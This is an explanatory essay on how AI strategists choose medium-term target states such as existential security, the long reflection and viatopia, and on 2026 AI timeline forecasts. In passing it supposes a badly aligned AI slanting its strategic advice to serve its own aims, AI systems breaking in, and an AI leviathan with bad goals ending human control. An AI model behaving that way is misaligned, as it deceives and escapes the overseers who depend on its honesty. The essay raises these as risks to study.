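# Choosing medium-term goals for the world during the transition to advanced AI

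## What a medium-term target state is and why strategists look for one

A medium-term target state is a condition of the world, short of any final ideal, that people try to bring about within years or a few decades. Researchers use the idea in AI strategy, a small field that studies what governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders should do as AI grows more capable. They disagree about what the best possible future would look like, and some doubt that anyone alive could describe it. A target state gives them something nearer to plan for. Examples are a world in which outside inspectors can examine every very powerful AI system, a worldwide halt to the development of more capable systems, and a secure lead in AI for one group of countries.

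### Basic terms

The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from today's systems to ones that can do most of the work that shapes the world, such as research, engineering, administration and war. Nobody knows how long it will last. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across all domains, which is how the philosopher William MacAskill uses the word in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot run a negotiation is not superintelligent. AI could therefore greatly change economies and armies before anyone builds superintelligence.

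Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Developers and users may want different things, and writers have not settled whose intentions should count. Luke Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) replaces "users" with "designers" in a borrowed definition, but takes no strong stance between the two. Alignment also does not guarantee a good result, because an aligned system serving a dictator does what the dictator wants.

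Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse. Constitutions and borders are already weak examples. AI could make much stronger lock-in possible, because a ruler whose soldiers and police are machines no longer needs human ones to cooperate.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that kills a billion people is not an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovers, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overturn may be one even if it kills few people. Some kinds of lock-in would therefore be existential catastrophes, which is a large part of why strategists care about what condition the AI transition leaves the world in, as well as whether people survive it.

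### Ideals, targets, policies and forecasts

In debates about AI, people often mix up a final ideal, a target state, a policy and a forecast. The following examples concern the oversight of very powerful AI systems, and their date and percentage are invented. A final ideal might be a civilisation in which everyone flourishes and no one lives under a power they cannot contest. A target state might be that by 2035, developers in every country let outside inspectors test any system above some level of capability before it is used. A policy might be a law that obliges developers in one country to register their large training runs. A forecast might be "There is a 20% chance that worldwide inspection exists by 2035."

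The target differs from the ideal in that an observer could check in 2035 whether the world had reached it. It also requires much less agreement about what is ultimately good. A libertarian and a socialist could both want inspection, for different reasons and with different hopes for what comes later. MacAskill compares the situation to being lost in the wilderness, where travellers may not know where they should end up but know that higher ground would let them survey the terrain. A target state is valuable mostly for what it makes possible afterwards, so it need not be pleasant in itself. A worldwide halt to AI development would delay new medicines, and its supporters may accept that delay because of what they expect to follow.

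Targets and policies are easier to confuse, partly because people often use one word for both. "A pause" can mean a law against large training runs or a condition in which nobody is training more capable systems. A parliament could pass the law and still not bring about that condition, because developers might move abroad. A treaty or an agreement among companies could bring it about without the law. Someone who distinguishes the target from the policy can abandon a failing policy without giving up the target.

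Forecasting a state does not imply preferring it. People can reasonably oppose a state they think almost certain, and work for one they think unlikely, if their work makes enough difference. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one good state has a 5% chance of arriving without any effort and a 15% chance with it, while another, equally good, has a 90% chance either way. Effort does more good when directed at the first. Forecasts still limit the choice of target, because a state that no feasible effort could bring about in the time available is an ideal rather than a target.

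### Where the question came from

The search for target states began largely as a funding problem. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, started funding work on AI governance in about 2015 and struggled to find enough grants that met its standard. Muehlhauser, who led that programme, gave several reasons in 2021, including that very few people shared its longtermist outlook, which gives great weight to how the far future goes. This would have mattered less if the programme had known which "intermediate goals" to pursue, because it could then have funded anyone who was good at advancing them, longtermist or not. But after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely.

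Muehlhauser did think a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, such as particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that complex AI systems are safe and secure. Neither of these goals implies anything about who should build very powerful AI, or when.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put those matters on the research agenda. He had argued in *Most important century*, a series of essays, that humanity may be living in the most important century of all time. On 24 February 2022 he published a list of questions on which he thought research could help most. Among them, Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, asked how to value various "medium-run outcomes" relative to each other. He gave three examples, all about transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world roughly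 as much as the Industrial Revolution did:

- one country develops it first, or another country does;
- one company develops it first, or another company does;
- it arrives five years sooner, or five years later, than it otherwise would have.

Strictly speaking, these are events, whereas a target state is a condition that lasts for a while. The events matter because of the conditions they would create, such as one country holding a technology that its rivals lack.

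Karnofsky thought the question was worth working on because, if researchers could show that even one such outcome was a good bet, a major push toward it could follow. He guessed that for many of these outcomes a funder could productively spend billions of dollars on raising the odds. He thought funders held back because they doubted whether the outcomes were good, and that before spending that much they would want to feel that the outcome was "at least a somewhat robustly good bet". By this he meant a bet that may have downsides but still looks good after the best reasoning and discussion that people can reasonably manage.

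The guess about billions is the weaker step. Karnofsky did not estimate how much the money would change the odds that one country rather than another develops transformative AI first, and a philanthropist trying to influence that outcome has to compete with governments. His condition about a good bet seems right, and if anything it deserves more emphasis than the sum of money, because spending heavily to bring about an outcome that turns out to be harmful is worse than spending nothing.

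It is also hard to meet. Delaying transformative AI by five years would give alignment researchers more time to work, but it would also give a careless developer more time to catch up with a careful one. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how difficult alignment is, the first question on the same list. Karnofsky thought that good arguments that alignment is very difficult would justify spending heavily on persuasion and on cooperation between developers, while good arguments for the opposite view would justify speeding up the countries, companies and people most likely to decide wisely. The difficulty of alignment is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change which option a person prefers. Colleagues of his were already trying to work through such comparisons in a rough spreadsheet model.

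People also disagreed about why the field had so few agreed targets. Muehlhauser blamed the difficulty of the problem. Several people, himself included, had spent years on it, and it was not clear that they had made much progress. This surprised weeatquince, a commenter on his post, who thought serious attempts would have left traces, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and attempts to build consensus, and that there were hardly any. Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that all organisations of more than one person together had fewer than 20 people working full-time on questions like those on his list, which lends the commenter some support. With so few people at work, slow progress is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable.

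A list of goals did appear soon afterwards. In October and November 2022, two researchers sent a questionnaire to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about the field, and 107 replied. The questionnaire, reported in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, published under their forum names), asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. It also asked for each person's "theory of victory", the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. A target state is one point along the route that a theory of victory describes.

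### Why not simply solve problems as they come?

More recent arguments for target states have less to do with what funders can buy. MacAskill starts with the problems he sees in the two obvious alternatives. One is to work out the ideal society and aim straight for it. He points out that every generation has included people who were sure they knew what a perfect society would be, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. The other is to deal with the most urgent problems one by one, without any large picture, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he objects that the AI transition will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way of ranking them. Listing the urgent problems doesn't settle, for example, whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and invest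 in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate.

Defenders of piecemeal work can fairly reply that people tackling urgent problems one at a time would still try to reduce the risk of catastrophe, increase wealth and improve coordination between countries. A target state is useful only if aiming for it sometimes leads to different actions. The pace of AI is probably the best example of where it would, but only a fairly specific target will settle whether to speed up or slow down. "A safe and prosperous world with its options open" is compatible with either. A more precise target can guide decisions better, but more people will find something in it to reject.

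A widely accepted target might also help rivals cooperate. In 2022, Karnofsky had the impression that the leading AI companies wanted to do the right thing with transformative AI, had very little to say about what that would be, and made pessimistic assumptions about what others would do with it. He thought a well-worked-out vision of a good outcome could quickly win wide endorsement from them. But this was one observer's impression of a handful of companies, and it is easy for a company to endorse a vision before it has to give something up.

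By 2026 the question had become part of a wider research programme. The agenda of Forethought, a research group MacAskill co-founded, includes mapping out a desirable "viatopia", his word for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) name "identifying medium-term states we'd like to steer toward" as a priority for strategists. They think strategists should put off questions that later researchers, with much better AI to help them, could answer more easily.

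The three of them disagree that strategy for the early part of the transition is finished and only implementation remains. They suggest looking for variables that make later events more likely to go well, such as how widely power is spread, whether people have used up some critical resource, or which institutions persist. Each of these could supply a target, so strategists might be able to aim for a desirable range on one important variable without describing a whole world. Their essay is an agenda, however, and they do not say what the range should be for any of the variables.

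### Three kinds of candidate

Some proposals describe a state by where it could lead. Existential security is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible, either permanently or for long enough to plan. The long reflection is a stable, safe period in which humanity debates what to do with the future before committing itself. Viatopia is a more general idea, and the long reflection could be one version of it. These descriptions capture fairly directly what people want from an intermediate state, but recognising such a state is harder than describing it. Vaintrob and colleagues list as an open question how anyone could tell that a world is on a good track.

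Other proposals concern who controls AI. Countries might agree to halt or slow its development, or build the most powerful systems together in a joint project. One country might keep a lead, rivals might deter each other from seeking dominance, or many developers might stay roughly level. Karnofsky's examples about countries and companies belong here. In practice, so does his example about timing, because a five-year delay requires someone who can impose it or a group that can agree to it. Outsiders can often tell, at least roughly, whether one of these situations holds. People disagree much more about whether a given situation is good. An American and a Chinese official may agree on which country is ahead and draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

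Other proposed targets are milestones in research and judgement. One is that researchers can verify an advanced system's goals before anyone relies on it. Another is that governments and the public can understand fast-moving events well enough to respond sensibly. Muehlhauser's 2021 goals were early, modest versions of such milestones. People who disagree about which country should lead may still agree on a milestone like these. But reaching one does not determine who holds power, and a safety discovery helps only if those who control the most powerful systems act on it.

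Many actual plans combine these. A slowdown could give researchers time to reach a milestone, and the milestone could be a step toward existential security. Combinations can also hide disagreements. Two people may campaign for the same slowdown even though one wants it to end once researchers can verify that a system is safe and the other wants it to continue after that. They may not notice the difference until researchers reach that milestone.

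Strategists first have to decide how far ahead to aim, because a state that makes sense as a goal for the next five years may be useless as a goal for the next fifty. They can then describe the candidate states precisely enough to compare them and estimate the value of each. They have to choose one even though the estimates will be poor and the people concerned will not share the same values. Governments and laboratories then have to turn the chosen target into laws, budgets and decisions about which systems to build and release, and they need to know what evidence should lead them to change the target.

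## How far ahead to aim

Strategists who aim too near may reach a state that doesn't lead to a good future, but aiming too far ahead means relying on guesses about a world nobody has seen. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argue that people working today should concentrate on the early part of the AI transition, which they guess will last about five years.

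### The just-in-time argument

They start from the premise that AI strategy has more open questions than the people in the field can answer in the time they have. At some point, though, AI systems will be able to do much of this research and more people will be paying attention to it, so humanity will have far more capacity for it than it has now. Work done today on a question that could have waited may turn out to be worth a hundredth of what it seemed, because later researchers could have done it quickly and better. Today's work keeps its value if it informs a decision that people must make before the extra capacity arrives, or if it makes that capacity arrive sooner or in a better form. They conclude that strategists should put those kinds of work first, and call this a "just-in-time" perspective.

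The argument depends on AI progress being at least somewhat gradual, with AI changing the world in small ways before large ones. If superintelligence appeared with almost no warning, there would be no period beforehand in which AI could help with strategy research.

Vaintrob and colleagues would assume that a late-stage question can wait unless someone gives a specific reason why it can't. Strategists often justify work on such questions by pointing out that they are important and neglected, which would not be reason enough here. By this standard, deciding how to divide up galaxies can wait, and so can designing a legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents, though rules for managing weaker AI systems may be needed soon. They would still do a brief first analysis of many postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

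The authors advise anyone choosing a target state to aim for a good position at the end of the early period. They place that end a month or two after capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this is 5 years away, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15 years. Counted from 2026, that is 2031, with a range of about 2027 to 2041.

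Capacity must double about 6.6 times to grow 100-fold. If it doubled every 4 months, the early period would end in about 2.2 years. If it doubled once a year, the period would end in about 6.6 years. These doubling times are illustrative and do not come from any measurement of strategy research. An early period of 5 years would require capacity to double about every 9 months, and the two ends of the range would require doublings about every 3 months and every 27 months.

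Steady doubling is a simplification. Capacity could jump when AI systems become able to do the research without supervision, or stall if they stay poor at one essential part of it. It would also be hard to tell when the marker had been reached, since a hundred times as many strategy papers might contain only a few times as much understanding.

### The foresight horizon

Cotton-Barratt gives a more general reason for not planning too far ahead. He pictures the future as covered in a fog that thickens with distance, and marks two points in it. The planning horizon, which he usually puts less than twenty years away, is the point beyond which people can no longer prepare sensibly for specific events. The foresight horizon is where people mostly stop being able to predict what difference their actions will make. He finds it hard to reason about anything more than a thousand years off, and thinks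 the foresight horizon may be much closer. Faster technological change could bring both horizons nearer in calendar time.

Vaintrob and colleagues use the same phrase for something more modest. They suggest thinking about what might happen between the end of the early period and the point at which the world economy has grown a hundredfold, and not much about what follows. At hypothetical growth rates of 3% and 30% a year, that stretch would last about 156 years and less than 18 years, respectively. A horizon set by how much the world has changed can therefore be many decades away or quite close.

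Tests of forecasting skill cover much shorter spans. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That result compares two groups and does not establish a limit on how far ahead people can forecast. But 300 days is much less than five years, and a strategist who writes confidently about 2040 has no comparable forecasting record.

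Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for very stable states. If humanity dies out, we can predict that it will still be extinct in ten thousand years without predicting what happens in between. Extinction is at the centre of a basin of attraction, a set of conditions from which a system tends to move toward, and stay near, one outcome. An action that changes the odds of entering such a basin has predictable effects far beyond the foresight horizon. He sees this as the reasoning behind Maxipok, the principle of minimising existential risk. He thinks "good reflective governance" may be another such basin, but he doesn't think anyone understands it well enough to plan how to reach it soon.

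This exception matters a lot when choosing a target, because a target can rule out outcomes that would last very far into the future even if its plans for what to build cover only the next few years. For example, preventing an unremovable dictatorship in the next five years is a short-range plan, but its benefits might last as long as the dictatorship would have.

### Reasoning back from the far future

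Vaintrob and colleagues contrast their approach with one they call "Big things first", which means thinking hard about the whole future and following the arguments to whatever will eventually matter most. There is a good case for this, because a position is good or bad only in relation to what comes next, and most of what comes next lies beyond the early period. Knowing which endgames are winning helps a chess player judge the middle of the game. Strategists could do something similar by backcasting (describing a later state and working back to what must be true earlier).

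The three authors concede that it can also sometimes be easier to analyse what happens as AI becomes extremely capable than what happens at a given point on a realistic path. And some problems may need many years of thought in sequence, which having many AI researchers could not shorten. Their example is how beings of vastly different size and intelligence could live together in healthy ways.

They nevertheless doubt that anyone can reason backwards through several eras, each with an enormous number of options, and reach a conclusion worth trusting. To illustrate with invented numbers, a strategist who reasons back through five periods, with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, has about a 33% chance of getting all five right. The objection is weaker when many different chains of reasoning lead to the same conclusion. Almost every route to a good far future requires humanity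 to survive, and one wrong step in the reasoning doesn't change that.

The chain would also be much shorter if superintelligence came suddenly. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's, with similar governments and companies, and strategists could plan for its arrival directly. Few other people would be preparing for it, so each person's work might count for more.

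Forethought does not find this case compelling, but does not call a focus on the sudden path clearly wrong. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and current systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of the world. AI might first reshape the economy, or the way people find information and coordinate, and a plan that relied on today's institutions would then be out of date. This reply depends on there being enough time for such changes before superintelligence arrives, and the faster AI research speeds up, the less time there will be. Some of the news from late 2026 makes the sudden path harder to dismiss than it was a year earlier.

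### Solving one problem at a time

Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering needs much less foresight, as does what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill treats the two as the same idea in his Forethought essay on viatopia.

Piecemeal reform appeals partly because past utopias look so bad in hindsight. It also lets reformers see whether they were right, and it doesn't require people to agree first on what the world should look like in 2050. For example, a regulator that requires AI companies to report break-ins by their own systems can find out within a year or two whether the reports arrive and whether anyone uses them, and can then change the rule.

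MacAskill doubts that this method can rank the many problems of the AI transition, and adds that without a longer view, people may sacrifice humanity's long-term flourishing for short-term wins. For example, a government might hand military decisions to AI systems because they make fewer mistakes this year, then discover that no human institution can take those decisions back. Trial and error works well when errors are small and reversible, but it cannot repair lock-in, and it works badly when new systems arrive faster than legislatures can change the law.

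The just-in-time view is closer to piecemeal engineering than to utopianism, because it also leaves distant questions to later people. The two differ over which near-term problems come first. A piecemeal engineer who goes by urgency will attend to whatever is already doing harm. Vaintrob and colleagues would also ask which current choices will be hard to reverse, including those nobody is complaining about yet. That seems the better way to choose problems, and the piecemeal method is probably still the best way to handle anything that can be undone.

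### Whether the help will come in time

The just-in-time argument relies on help that does not exist yet. A commenter on the essay accepted the logic but doubted that anyone could be so sure the help would arrive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that more than a hundred times as much work will be done on a question before people need the answer, and a 50% chance that almost no extra work will be done. Research done today would keep less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it would keep about half. If the chance of help were 90%, it would keep about a tenth.

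Halving a project's value often isn't enough to rule it out, because the best project on one topic can easily be more than twice as good as the best on another. The commenter therefore treated timing as one factor in choosing what to study, not as a filter. The same reasoning suggests how to divide a whole field's effort. If the value of one more unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done, W, and later work will overtake the topic with probability *p*, then the expected value of that unit is roughly proportional to (1 − *p*)/W. Effort is best divided when this value is equal across topics, so equally important topics should get work in proportion to 1 − *p*. A topic with a 90% chance of being overtaken would still get a tenth as much work as one with no chance of being overtaken.

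AI's help could fail in several ways. Rapid progress might happen inside one company that never does this research, and outsiders might not have access to its tools. AI might become very good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. An idea may also need years to win supporters after someone has worked it out. Another commenter pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, whereas monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them involve delays that more thinking can't remove.

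Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but thought that more than 90% confidence was often reasonable. He suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He also thought that anyone working on a question in case the help fails should plan specifically for worlds in which it fails, and ask whether they could do more good by making the help arrive. This advice is useful, but the Moon comparison is weaker because well over a century separated the Industrial Revolution from the first landing. With AI, the systems that could answer a strategic question may arrive within months of the systems that make it urgent.

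Help could also arrive on time but be bad. Vaintrob and colleagues worry that early systems might bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop". The evidence on ordinary forecasting is encouraging. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026. However, strategists mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how a halt to AI development would change the risk of war. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before that win, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts quoted there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. A badly aligned system could also slant its advice to suit its own aims, and the people who most needed the advice would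 be the least able to notice.

### What the forecasts of 2026 imply

The main forecasts published in 2026 give very different dates for events such as the automation of AI research or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. These events are related to the growth of strategy research, but the forecasts don't give dates for that growth itself.

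The slowest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

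The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario called AI 2027, expects much faster progress, and its forecasts moved earlier during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's August forecasts were only slightly shorter. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. A company with such a system and no human researchers would do better than one with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The forecasters also gave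 a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason for the change was a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of that happening by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their August models.

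The study deserves weight because METR saw unpublished data, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

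Earlier forecasts relied more on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In April, Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5. It has grown faster than expected at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but by 8 May METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. By August, however, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw "huge weaknesses" in using the horizon to predict automation. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

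The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, while data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons in messy real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He has little data from Anthropic, so his figures do not refute METR's study. Both could be right if AI is improving very fast at work that is easy to check and more slowly at other work, which includes strategy research. In that case, AI research could be largely automated some time before strategy research is, and the early period, as Vaintrob and colleagues define it, would contain some of the most dangerous events of the transition.

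Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Eighteen months is a short record, but it is a reason to give less weight to a median of 2050 and a weaker reason to accept 2027. Even Zvi, a blogger who expects very fast AI progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

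If the AI Futures Project is right, a target has to be reachable within a year or two, mostly by governments, companies and officials already in place. A new international organisation would probably come too late. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts are right, there would be time to build one, and to replace it if it worked badly. Those forecasts still don't justify aiming as far ahead as 2050, because AI could multiply research capacity a hundredfold long before it outperforms professionals in every occupation. Even the slow forecasts support aiming no more than about 15 years ahead, which is the top of Vaintrob and colleagues' range.

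Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it takes too long to work when the crucial events come in 2027, or if it fails with no fallback when they come later. The same test favours target states whose essential parts could exist by the end of 2027 and would still be worth having in 2040. Outside inspection of powerful systems might pass, at least in a rough form. Emergency powers that only make sense for a crisis in 2027 would fail, because a government might still hold them in 2040.

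People choosing a goal can also change how much time they have to reach it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments did this, the forecast would no longer apply, and strategists could reasonably aim further ahead.

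## States defined by where they could lead: existential security, the long reflection and viatopia

Strategists define some target states by what people could do after reaching them. These definitions leave open which countries or companies would hold power in the meantime. Nearly all of them require safety first, because a civilisation can't reach a better future if it destroys itself.

### Existential security

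In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divided humanity's long-term task into three stages. People would first reach existential security by drastically cutting the risk of existential catastrophe. They would then spend a long time working out what is of value, and only after that try to achieve it.

A low risk this year is not enough, because risk accumulates. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* every year, humanity's chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A constant risk of 1% a year may sound tolerable, but it gives about a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century and more than 99% within 500 years. Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% a year and falls steadily, halving every ten years. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 14%, and almost all of that danger comes in the first fifty years. (These rates are illustrative.)

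The two cases differ so much because the falling risks add up to about 15 percentage points however far ahead one looks, while the constant ones add up without limit. A constant risk would be acceptable if it were small enough. At one in ten million a year, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of surviving for ten thousand years. But with large nuclear arsenals in place and AI improving quickly, it would be hard to argue that the risk is already near that low, so in practice existential security has to mean a risk that keeps falling.

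It is also hard to tell from experience whether a society is secure. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a world with a 1% chance of nuclear war each year would still have about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Convergence Analysis, a research group that thinks existential security should be the central goal of AI governance, does not count nuclear deterrence as a secure state, because deterrence works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally.

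The group's own standard is an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. At a constant risk, that time is 1/*r*, so a thousand years corresponds to a risk of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century. This would be a great improvement on 1% a year, but calling it negligible is a stretch. How secure a society needs to be also depends on how long it intends to wait before the next stage. A risk of 0.1% a year would be far too high for a civilisation that meant to reflect for ten thousand years, because it would have only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving that long.

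### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis defines a theory of victory as an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a secure state that must leave humanity's options open, which rules out a stable tyranny, however safe. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out hoping that every AI company will stop work voluntarily. It must also guide action, which rules out counting on an unforeseen technical barrier to halt AI progress. A complete theory would probably be a set of conditional plans, with one for if alignment is hard and another for if it is easy.

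The group favors working this way for two practical reasons: people usually find it easier to plan for one outcome than to avoid several, and efforts to guard against separate dangers can undermine one another. For example, a government might try to prevent terrorists from misusing powerful AI by letting only two companies build it, but this would also make it easier for those companies to seize power.

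Convergence Analysis examines three endgames without choosing between them: an international moratorium on the most capable AI, an "AI leviathan" and defensive acceleration. An AI leviathan is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Defensive acceleration, a term from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, means using AI to strengthen defences, such as cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, until defence stays permanently ahead of attack. Profit-seeking companies would probably not do this without public money or regulation, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will help defenders or attackers more. The group suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another plan than alone.

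A leviathan would solve the problem of enforcement if people could control it. Convergence Analysis suggests rejecting it if the chance that the first transformative AI system pursues bad goals is higher than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without a leviathan. This test seems wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 30% and 20%. The test would reject the leviathan even though it has a 70% chance of working. A sound comparison must also include what happens if each plan fails, which may count against the leviathan. A leviathan with bad goals could end humanity's control over its future, while a moratorium that collapsed after ten years would still have given researchers that time.

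All three plans concern AI, but a state that is secure against AI may not be secure against other threats. A moratorium might leave humanity without tools that would have prevented a pandemic. If two plans reduce AI risk equally, Convergence Analysis therefore prefers the one that brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

### The long reflection

Once humanity is safe, Ord would have it begin the long reflection. Estimates of how long this should last differ enormously. Ord suggested centuries or more, while Hilary Greaves and colleagues at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda. The writer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, suggested perhaps a million.

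The case for waiting so long is that some decisions are both enormous and permanent. The Oxford agenda, as quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), gives the example of whether to try to spread to the stars. A civilisation that sent out self-copying probes might be unable to call them back if it later decided it had given them the wrong instructions. Waiting would sacrifice little by comparison. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten thousand years would use up 0.001% of it. That calculation treats all future time alike, which people alive now might not accept, but a long reflection would have to forbid only what nobody could undo, so new medicines and economic growth could continue.

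The Oxford agenda left open whether humanity will ever be in a situation that warrants a long reflection, and how to organise one if so. Critics have focused on the second question. *Long reflection*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* and the economist Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) with the objection that a society cannot hold off irreversible choices without making the decisions it meant to reflect on. For example, people might disagree about whether to create digital minds that can suffer and be happy. Banning such minds until the debate ends would give opponents what they want for the next ten thousand years, while allowing them could soon lead to billions of digital people whom nobody could justly delete.

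Supporters can reply that some choices are harder to undo than others, and that a ban could cover only the few most permanent ones. That would make the ban smaller, but somebody would still have to decide what it covers and enforce it everywhere, because one group that launched probes would defeat its purpose.

Because safety may have to be enforced, reaching it may itself require irreversible choices. Nick Bostrom has considered greatly expanded policing and global governance as a way to stop small groups from using extremely destructive technologies. A government with those powers might suppress dissent, or make people so cautious that they stopped thinking freely. The forum article concludes from such trade-offs that it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as separate, successive stages. People would already be settling some questions about values while they made the world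 safe.

One reply is to limit the enforcer's power. The economist Samuel Hammond argues for a "bounded leviathan" that humans could still control. Convergence Analysis points out that the limits might make it worse at enforcement, and that a malicious or foolish group could try to take over the controls. Both dangers seem real, and designers would probably have to accept some of each. Ord's order of stages is still sensible for measures that reduce risk without giving anyone much new power, such as better ventilation against airborne diseases, but it works less well for a worldwide surveillance system.

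A long reflection could also last too long. People who had lived for centuries under a ban on permanent change might come to see the ban as right in itself, and officials whose jobs depended on it would have reasons to agree. If ending the reflection required nearly everyone's consent, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, but if a bare majority were enough, that majority could impose its values on the rest forever. A faction might also dominate the debate by controlling schools or the AI systems that people consulted.

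Whether a long reflection is worth these drawbacks depends partly on values. People who are happy for competition to decide what people care about in a million years have little reason to delay progress for philosophical debate. Those who think competition could wipe out most of what makes life worthwhile have a strong reason, but they also have the most to fear from a reflection that goes wrong, because it could shape the whole future.

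AI also complicates the timetable, because an aligned superintelligence might do ten thousand years' worth of moral philosophy in an afternoon. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether it would be much better than humans at answering these questions. It would probably be better at finding arguments, but its developers would first have to decide whose intentions it should follow and how it should treat moral disagreement, so some reflection has to come before it. People might also need time to live with an answer before they could sensibly endorse it. AI therefore weakens the case for delaying permanent choices less than it weakens the case for a reflection lasting thousands of years.

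### Good reflective governance
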